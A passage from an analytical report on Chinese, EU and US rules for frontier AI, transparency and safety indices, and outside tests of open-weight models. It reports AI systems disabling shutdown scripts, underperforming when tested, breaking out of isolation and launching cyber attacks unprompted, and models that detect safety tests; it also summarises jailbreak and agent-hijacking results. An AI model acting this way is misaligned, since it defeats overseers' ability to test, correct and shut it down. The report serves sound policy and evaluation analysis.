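Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values". These include subversion, separatism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in fields like medicine and finance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a related draft standard on training data. The translation, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. When CSET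 published the translation, it had not seen a public copy of the final version's full text.

No category deals specifically with biological weapons, cyber attacks or a model that evades control. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but testers judge only whether an answer contains forbidden content, not how much it would help someone make the weapon. The procedure for the 90% test doesn't call for jailbreaks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, has said that China's frontier rules don't require regular red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers). According to ChinAI's account of her view, the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

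Because there is a single pass rate, a model can also pass while failing whole categories of risk. The standard's minimum for a risk such as privacy is 20 questions, or 1% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could give a bad answer to every question in nine such categories and still pass with about 91%, provided it did well on everything else. Each company also writes its own questions, so a 93% from one lab and a 96% from another wouldn't be comparable.

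The 90% applies to what the model itself produces, before any other software processes it. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did much worse without the company's risk control system, which people who download the weights don't get. A published pass rate would therefore give them some information about the model they are running, at least for ordinary questions about content.

### Labels, incidents and software flaws

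The labelling rules apply once the chatbot is running. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) specifies visible and hidden labels. Unlike the filing standard, it is mandatory, and it took effect on 1 September 2025. A visible label can be a line of text beside an answer or a mark on a picture. For audio, the standard allows a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The hidden label is stored in a file's metadata and identifies the service that made the content.

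These labels are the most public of the disclosures, but they describe the output, not the model. They also depend on the company that runs the service, so a person who runs downloaded weights on their own computer gets unlabeled text unless they add a label themselves.

The incident rules apply to operators of networks in China. A company outside government and critical infrastructure has four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial CAC, and must later send an analysis of the causes. Whether an incident is serious depends on the damage, such as a leak of more than a million people's data or losses above 5 million yuan. An agent that broke out of a sandbox and harmed nothing would probably not qualify, even though a safety researcher would want to know about it. It is less clear whether the rules cover an attack by a Chinese lab's agents on a foreign company, because they were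 written with harm to China in mind.

The vulnerability provisions restrict publication more directly. People who find a flaw normally can't publish it before the software's maker has a fix, and they can't give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the maker. These rules may be part of why Z.ai removed its public ledger, but the company hasn't said so, and Colville reports that the ledger was said to list only flaws that were already public.

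### The September 2026 framework

Chinese officials do discuss the dangers that the filing tests leave out. On 14 September 2026 TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The section on model risks describes models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. Its examples include unnamed models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and got into real systems to improve their scores. A later section covers agents that start cyber attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

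TC260 warns that outsiders can't easily audit the safeguards of closed models, and that users can strip the safeguards from open models, leaving developers unable to repair every copy. It also lists unrecorded training-data sources as a risk. Several of the technical reports discussed earlier don't fully disclose these sources, though the labs may have recorded them internally.

The framework isn't binding. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes its contents as recommendations. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on Chinese state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that it isn't mandatory but called it a ruler that regulators can measure a company against. So it may have some force in practice, though labs can legally ignore it.

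The testing behind it is also unfinished. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun of a state research institute on combining companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same article, a CAC official, Wang Zhiwei, says that China still needs routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Companies are already supposed to look for backdoors regularly under the filing standard, so that rule seems to predate the means of checking compliance.

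Yearly guidance of this kind is a deliberate choice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the 2025 version, observed that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI and was using these updates to keep its influence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the same version went much further than the first on open-source models and catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 adds five grades of risk and an appendix on agents, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. The appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a human approve risky actions.

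Two proposals could make some of this mandatory. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. In May 2026, an expert panel suggested requiring only registration for basic open-source tools, requiring a security review for advanced ones, and keeping the most sensitive models within China or unreleased. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* presents this as an idea under discussion. If it became law, labs might have to file information about the weights themselves, though not necessarily in public.

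### What the rules have made DeepSeek publish

The filing standard requires a chatbot's operator to tell the public whom the service suits and what it is for. The operator must also tell users about the service's limitations, the personal information it collects, and, in summary, the models and algorithms behind it. The standard doesn't require operators to disclose test results to the public or users.

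A document on DeepSeek's website, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, fits these requirements closely. The connection is an inference, because the document doesn't cite the filing standard and DeepSeek published it when the labelling rules took effect. The document explains that a model predicts one token after another and may make things up. It describes filters that remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement from the pre-training data. A small part of the question-and-answer data for later training may be based on what users type, it says, but DeepSeek removes identifying details first and users can opt out. It also mentions DeepSeek's warnings on the welcome page, at the end of generated text and at the bottom of the chat window.

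This is a decent introduction for a member of the public. The problem for an assessor is that nothing in it, including its general claims about safety tests, is tied to a named model. For instance, it gives the parameter count as "billions to trillions".

The short document DeepSeek produced to comply with Chinese law is also much less informative than what it has published voluntarily. The document says that DeepSeek's research team produces the question-and-answer pairs, manually or automatically, whereas the R1 supplement gave the number of examples, their subjects and the method. DeepSeek also produced an eleven-page safety report in response to *Nature*'s referees.

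### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the Act's recitals count a direct download as one way of doing that. Article 53 sets four basic duties. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office on request
- inform companies that build the model into their products about its abilities and limits
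- have a policy for respecting copyright
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public. European law, like Chinese law, sends most of the information to the authorities.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against cyber attack and report serious incidents. By the earlier estimates, V4-Pro is roughly at the law's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K3 is probably over it.

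Open models are partly exempt. The developer can skip the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and architecture are public. As Arab48 explains, the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Moonshot's more restrictive licence for K3 might not. If K3 is above the threshold, it is not exempt under any licence.

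These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them with fines a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as R1 and Qwen3, have until August 2027 to comply. V4 came out too late for that grace period, so DeepSeek should already have published a summary of its training data. The two paragraphs in V4's technical report name no sources and would be a poor substitute for that summary.

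Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Not signing doesn't break the law, since a company can prove compliance in other ways, but it leaves outsiders knowing less about what the company has promised.

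On 29 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and others about copyright and missing training summaries. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training summaries. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about 10 companies received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright and data. Her figures are the better ones to quote, and judging by them, "more than 30" seems to have been the total for both kinds of request.

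Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests, and puts the possible fines at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Virkkunen confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic by name but no Chinese firm, so there is no basis here for saying that DeepSeek or Alibaba is under investigation. A request is a preliminary step and doesn't establish a breach.

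If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq. It hardly needs the developer's help if the model's weights are open. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is already studying Chinese open-weight models on its own computers, without special access from their developers, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported, citing Politico. The study is a scientific comparison that also covers American and European models, not an enforcement case.

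### California and New York

Two American states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and allows 72 hours for an incident report.

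Neither law exempts foreign companies, but both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, almost five times as many as V4-Pro used. On the published figures, the laws don't cover the open Chinese models whose compute outsiders can estimate. Nobody outside ByteDance or Alibaba can be confident that the same is true of their closed models. The heaviest duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which the big Chinese technology groups easily exceed. Even if a model were above the compute threshold, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets.

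### Whether filing can replace publication

Defenders of the Chinese system can reasonably argue that it is stricter than it looks from abroad. Mint, an Indian newspaper, points out that many of China's safeguards come from the government and don't depend on companies' voluntary commitments. A Chinese lab can't rewrite Article 17 the way Anthropic could rewrite its own promise to pause. Regulators can also demand material that readers of Western system cards don't see, such as records of where each batch of training data came from, and they can refuse a filing until the company fixes any problems they find.

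Enforcement of the filing rules inside China doesn't help a hospital in Brazil that has downloaded the model's weights. The filing covers a service in China, including its keyword filters and monitoring staff, but the hospital has only the model. The hospital can't see the test questions or the pass rate, and it may not know which version the company tested. If the model later proves easy to misuse, the CAC can order changes to the Chinese app but can't change the copy in Brazil. The filing standard also has no test for biological or cyber misuse, so even perfect enforcement would give the hospital no evidence on either.

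State-linked testing doesn't fill the reporting gap. In July 2025 CAICT, the research academy that runs voluntary safety evaluations, published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk and nine medium risk. But ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of its results. Readers can't tell, for example, which Chinese reasoning model's harmful output tripled under attack.

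Labs are partly choosing not to publish their results. The filing standard requires companies to keep assessment records, including after every important update, and does not ban publishing the results. A lab could release the pass rate, the number of questions for each risk and the exact model version without revealing the questions. Foreign customers can ask for those three things before signing a contract. Until a lab provides them, the entry for its legal filings should read "filed, results not published".

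## Reading the transparency and safety indices

Labs publish little of what they file with regulators, so outside graders mostly work from the same public documents an assessor would read. Two indices cover Chinese companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), by researchers at Stanford and three other American universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (the FLI index), experts grade companies' safety practices. DeepSeek scored 32 in the FMTI, only three points below OpenAI, but it failed in the FLI index, where OpenAI got a C.

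### How the FMTI works

The FMTI has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, 34 of them cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. The scoring went as follows, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

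1. The researchers scored one flagship model per company, as of May 2025. For DeepSeek this was R1, and for Alibaba it was Qwen3.
2. They asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven did. For six others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers wrote the reports themselves from public documents. They searched by hand and with an AI agent, and checked what the agent found.
3. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.
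4. Every company received its draft scores, even if it hadn't taken part, and had a week to send a first reply. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average at this stage.

Zhipu (Z.ai) didn't answer the invitation and Baidu declined, so neither has a score. The FMTI covers only two of the ten Chinese developers introduced earlier.

IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 40.69, which the researchers round to 40 in some places and 41 in others. One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the 40.69 average requires totals of 46 and 31.

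A company gets a point for disclosing a practice whether the practice is good or bad, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* takes its title from a fall in the average score, which was 58 in 2024. The fall is weak evidence of declining transparency because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and deliberately made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%, which is better evidence that openness is falling. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no earlier scores to compare.

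The December 2025 edition is the latest listed on the FMTI's page. The previous two came out in October 2023 and May 2024. Because the index has no fixed publication month, an assessor should check for a newer edition before quoting these scores.

### Where DeepSeek and Alibaba won points

The table converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues published into points. It includes OpenAI because its total is close to DeepSeek's. The totals also include eleven indicators that the table doesn't list, on subjects such as data processing and accountability.

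| Subject (points available) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquires data (12) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Size and make-up of the data (5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compute (9) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Access to the model (4) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Risks (5) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mitigations in the model (5) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Release (8) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
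| Usage and impact (12) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rules for behaviour and use (9) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Mitigations for deployers and users (5) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total (100) | 32 | 26 | 35 |

DeepSeek and OpenAI have similar totals but nearly opposite strengths. DeepSeek scored 7 of the 12 points for model information, access and capabilities, while OpenAI scored 1. For model risks and mitigations, DeepSeek scored 2 of 10 points and OpenAI scored 7.

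DeepSeek and Alibaba got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 12, DeepSeek won the point on nine, including three for disclosing how long training took, what hardware it used and how it divided its computing. Alibaba won the remaining three, one for explaining how it versions and retires models and two for protections it offers developers and business customers.

The researchers explain some close decisions in their notes on each company. DeepSeek didn't get the point for disclosing how it acquires data, despite its statement about web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM objected that readers couldn't tell whether the e-books came from an existing dataset, or where all the data for the later stages came from.

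DeepSeek received two points for data processing because of a general statement on its website about filtering training data. The researchers treated the statement as applying to R1, though it could describe almost any DeepSeek model.

Alibaba lost the same two points despite giving more technical detail. Its Qwen3 report describes a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* says Alibaba didn't specify its processing methods or their purposes, or explain how it processed ordinary pre-training text. The decision is defensible because the indicator requires disclosure of all the methods, but those two points are a third of DeepSeek's six-point lead. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one company is more open than another.

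The researchers found a news report suggesting that Alibaba had licensed data from China Media Group, a state broadcaster. Alibaba got no point for it because its own documents don't mention the deal.

DeepSeek also received no point for its well-known cost figures. Wan and colleagues credit only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, with disclosing what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for its model, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. DeepSeek's figures leave out the cost of data and most earlier research, which may be why they didn't count.

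### A worked example: the Qwen3 report

Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report shows how one document can do well on method and score nothing on risk.

- Model information: the report gives the models' size and architecture, and the models from which Alibaba derived them. Alibaba won 3 of 4 points. It missed the one for the time and computing needed to run a set task on named hardware, which only IBM and Writer won.
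- Data: Alibaba won a point for its token count and two for naming the models that wrote its synthetic data and explaining why it used them.
- Capabilities: Alibaba won 2 of 4 points, for listing the skills it trained for and publishing test scores. It didn't release enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests. Nor did it measure how far the tests overlapped with the training data, which no company did.
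- Risks: the indicators ask which risks the developer considered, whether it tested for them before release, whether others can repeat the tests, and which outsiders took part. Alibaba won 0 of 5.
- Mitigations: the indicators ask what the developer did about the risks, how well it worked, and how it protects the weights from theft. Alibaba won 0 of 5.

Alibaba therefore scored eight points on the first three subjects and none of the ten available on the last two, a split that the total alone doesn't show.

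The main risk indicator requires a developer to test before release and publish the results at release. R1's safety report was published later, so it couldn't earn DeepSeek that point, even though the researchers had the supplement and cited it elsewhere in their notes. DeepSeek's only point on risks was for listing the ones it had considered.

### How FLI grades companies

The FLI index has 37 indicators in six domains. FLI's staff collect evidence on each indicator, and reviewers from a panel of seven experts give each company a letter grade for each domain rather than for each indicator. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

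If three reviewers gave a company a C, a D and an F, for example, the numbers would be 2, 1 and 0, which average 1, so the domain grade would be a D. One D and two Fs average 0.33, which is still an F because a D- needs 0.7. This is how companies with several Fs have scores well above zero.

The table shows results from the summer 2026 edition by the Future of Life Institute.

| Domain (indicators) | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
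|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
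| Overall grade | C+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, the domain that relies most on how models perform on outside safety benchmarks. Both received a C-, above Meta's D- and one step below OpenAI's C. Reviewers also credited Alibaba with properly addressing an incident in which an agent had acted without permission.

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. FLI's evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek's V4 under both biological and cyber tests. It records a 43.2% score for Z.ai's GLM-5 on CyberGym, the benchmark on software flaws, but FLI notes that this was unrelated to risk assessment.

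Z.ai's FLI grade rose from an F in summer 2025 to a D that winter, then slipped to a D-. DeepSeek's went from F to D and back to F. Alibaba, which FLI first graded in winter 2025, has received a D- both times.

DeepSeek published its R1 safety report between the two 2025 editions, then released V4 without one before the summer 2026 edition. This would fit the rise and fall, but there are other possible causes. Since winter, FLI has added a reviewer and two indicators, on major incidents and military use. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered.

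DeepSeek may also drop out of the index. It had no top-ten model when FLI chose the companies in April 2026, and FLI kept it for one more edition because of its research.

### Why DeepSeek's results differ

Eight companies appear in both indices. The ranks below are among those eight.

| Company | FMTI score | FMTI rank | FLI score | FLI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
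| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 |

The indices agree more than DeepSeek's results suggest, since no other company's rank differs by more than two places between them. DeepSeek ranks three places lower in the FLI index because that index doesn't measure most of what DeepSeek discloses well. None of FLI's 37 indicators covers a model's architecture, training data or compute. Under technical specifications, FLI looks only for system prompts (a chatbot's standing instructions) and published descriptions of how a model should behave, and DeepSeek publishes neither.

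xAI shows the same effect in reverse. It disclosed much less than DeepSeek about how it built its model, but it had published a safety framework and some dangerous-capability results, which moved it ahead of DeepSeek in the FLI index.

DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral in both indices, but its 14-point FMTI lead comes from what it disclosed about building R1 and about the model itself. Mistral earned none of the 34 points for what goes into a model. It did better than DeepSeek on what happens after release, with 3 of 7 points for monitoring and 4 of 5 for mitigations for deployers and users, where DeepSeek earned none. Both companies failed in the FLI index, where DeepSeek led by only 0.14.

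The two indices also graded different DeepSeek models. The V4 report gives no chip count or training time, so DeepSeek might lose two of its four compute points if the FMTI researchers scored V4. Anyone who quotes an index score should therefore name the edition and the model, and give the score for the relevant subject as well as the total. For DeepSeek's safety disclosure, R1's score of 1 out of 5 on risks is more useful than the total of 32 out of 100.

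### Whether the grading is fair to Chinese labs

Scores on both indices depend partly on companies' cooperation. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists who wrote each FMTI report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that didn't. Cooperation can raise a score directly, because some indicators give a company a point for stating that it doesn't have the information, such as the working conditions of the people who label its data. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the effort companies put in.

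But companies with more to show may also be more willing to take part. Without IBM, Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, the cooperating companies averaged 36.5, not far above DeepSeek's score. Meta cooperated and still scored one point less than DeepSeek. Meta had issued no technical report for its flagship, Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025).

Answering FLI's survey made little visible difference to the grades. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba didn't, yet their overall scores differ by 0.01. Both companies also got a D in information sharing, even though answering the survey is one of the indicators in that domain.

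A company fairly loses points in a transparency index for not disclosing information, because the index measures disclosure. In a safety index, missing information is harder to interpret. FLI admits that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies claim. Its reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. An F from FLI is best read as meaning that the panel saw too little evidence of good practice.

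Searching in English may also have lowered the Chinese companies' scores. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra round of searching for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but they accept that English queries on Google may still have missed some disclosures. Their comparison of search methods supports that concern. For Alibaba, the AI agent found information that the human researchers had missed on 16 indicators, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on another 16. They combined the results, but a third search might have found more.

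Some indicators are also based on Western institutions. FLI checks whether companies signed the EU's Code of Practice and whether they report to a G7 scheme on AI, though China isn't a G7 member. Wan and colleagues concede that some of their ideas may be American or Western, and that Chinese companies may work with their government in ways the FMTI doesn't account for.

FLI gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. This context seems to have helped the Chinese companies, because FLI writes that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. But the regulatory context can't excuse the gaps in risk assessment. FLI found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so the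 companies can't have been complying with one privately instead of publishing their tests.

Nationality explains little of the FMTI results. Excluding IBM, the eight other American companies average 36.5, while DeepSeek and Alibaba average 29. Excluding Writer as well lowers the American average to about 31.

A different objection applies only to FLI, which campaigns on AI policy as well as grading companies. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. FLI organised that statement, so it is partly grading companies on support for its own campaign. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, also leads a group that advocates AI regulation.

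FLI replies that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, leaves the grading to them and publishes the evidence they used. The statement can't have changed the results much. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, changing the grade for the statement from an F to an A+ would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, and DeepSeek would still fail with 0.54.

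## Using outside tests of open-weight models

Both indices rely mainly on documents. Outsiders can also download an open-weight model and test it themselves. A possible argument for open releases is therefore that a developer's own safety disclosures matter less if anyone can test its model.

The argument has strengths. Testers who run the weights on their own servers need no permission, can keep the same version for years, and can keep their questions secret from the developer. Results can also come quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and by 25 June two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it level with leading American models on some cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

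Outside tests sometimes cover subjects that a model's developer left out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes biological-weapons tests that Beam's developer ran on twelve open models, eight of them Chinese. One was GLM-5.3, whose own model card has no biology results. The comparison needs some care because the three models that graded many of the answers were also among the twelve tested.

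However, there are too few such tests to support the argument. In *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, the testers complain that independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". They believed theirs was the first on these three models, but the nonprofit FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro two months earlier, so even specialists can miss a published result.

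### Tests of capability

Outside testers can check developers' benchmark scores. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the weights itself and found V4-Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4-Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and by 16 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The wider gap on the private test may mean that V4-Pro's scores on public tests overstate its ability, or just that PortBench is harder.

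To combine its benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from exam marking. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and looks for the values that best fit the results if the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. A single score doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject, though. V4-Pro scored 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall but beat it on all three mathematics tests.

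Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, without using the developers' own services. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

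The simulated network has no active defenders, so the test may make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. But the institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. At advertised rates, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, and the institute's average over ten runs doesn't show what the best of 70 would achieve.

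The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 together for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

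Small differences in these scores mean little. GLM-5.2 got 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in a test CAISI finished two weeks earlier. That 3-point gap is larger than CAISI's stated error of 0.9 points, so something in the setup probably changed.

### Tests of safeguards

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, at the US government's expense, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even under jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit but gave no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

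The model resisted agent hijacking fairly well, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. None of the public attacks worked on it. Under attacks tailored to each model, it resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The nonprofit SaferAI reported a result that sounds harsher. It found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled professional work more than CAISI's malicious requests did. Dual-use tasks also have legitimate uses, so a sceptic could argue that a model that refused them all would be useless to many honest researchers. The Next Web got the finding from TechCrunch, so an assessor should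 go to SaferAI's own report to see what it asked the model to do, how it ran the model and who funded the work.

FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API instead of downloading the weights, as part of its own programme of testing models (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The testers sent harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro blocked every direct request, but the testers' attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every category. No attack took more than about two and a half hours of work. One weakness was already publicly known from the previous model, V3.2.

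The testers don't say how many requests they sent or how they judged success, so small differences within that range can't be interpreted. They also link the failures to open weights, which nobody can patch once people have copies, but DeepSeek could add a filter to its own API at any time. The company had an external risk control system for R1, and FAR.AI's results suggest that any such system on V4-Pro's API was off or ineffective.

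Even these results may be too favourable. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found early signs that Chinese models can detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in use would mislead both outside testers and its own developer.

CAISI also didn't test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, which is the test that open weights are most useful for. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

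### The political objection

Critics who call American comparisons political can cite the US government's own words. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's duties include looking for malign foreign influence.

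CAISI found that under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Results on party narratives depend heavily on language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

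There is also evidence of political influence over what gets published. In a Just Security article on Chinese models, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. He favours restrictions on Chinese models and criticises the government for being too slow.

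CAISI has a good defence of its measurements. For V4-Pro, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has also reported results that favour Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found V4-Pro cheaper than its closest American match on five of seven benchmarks.

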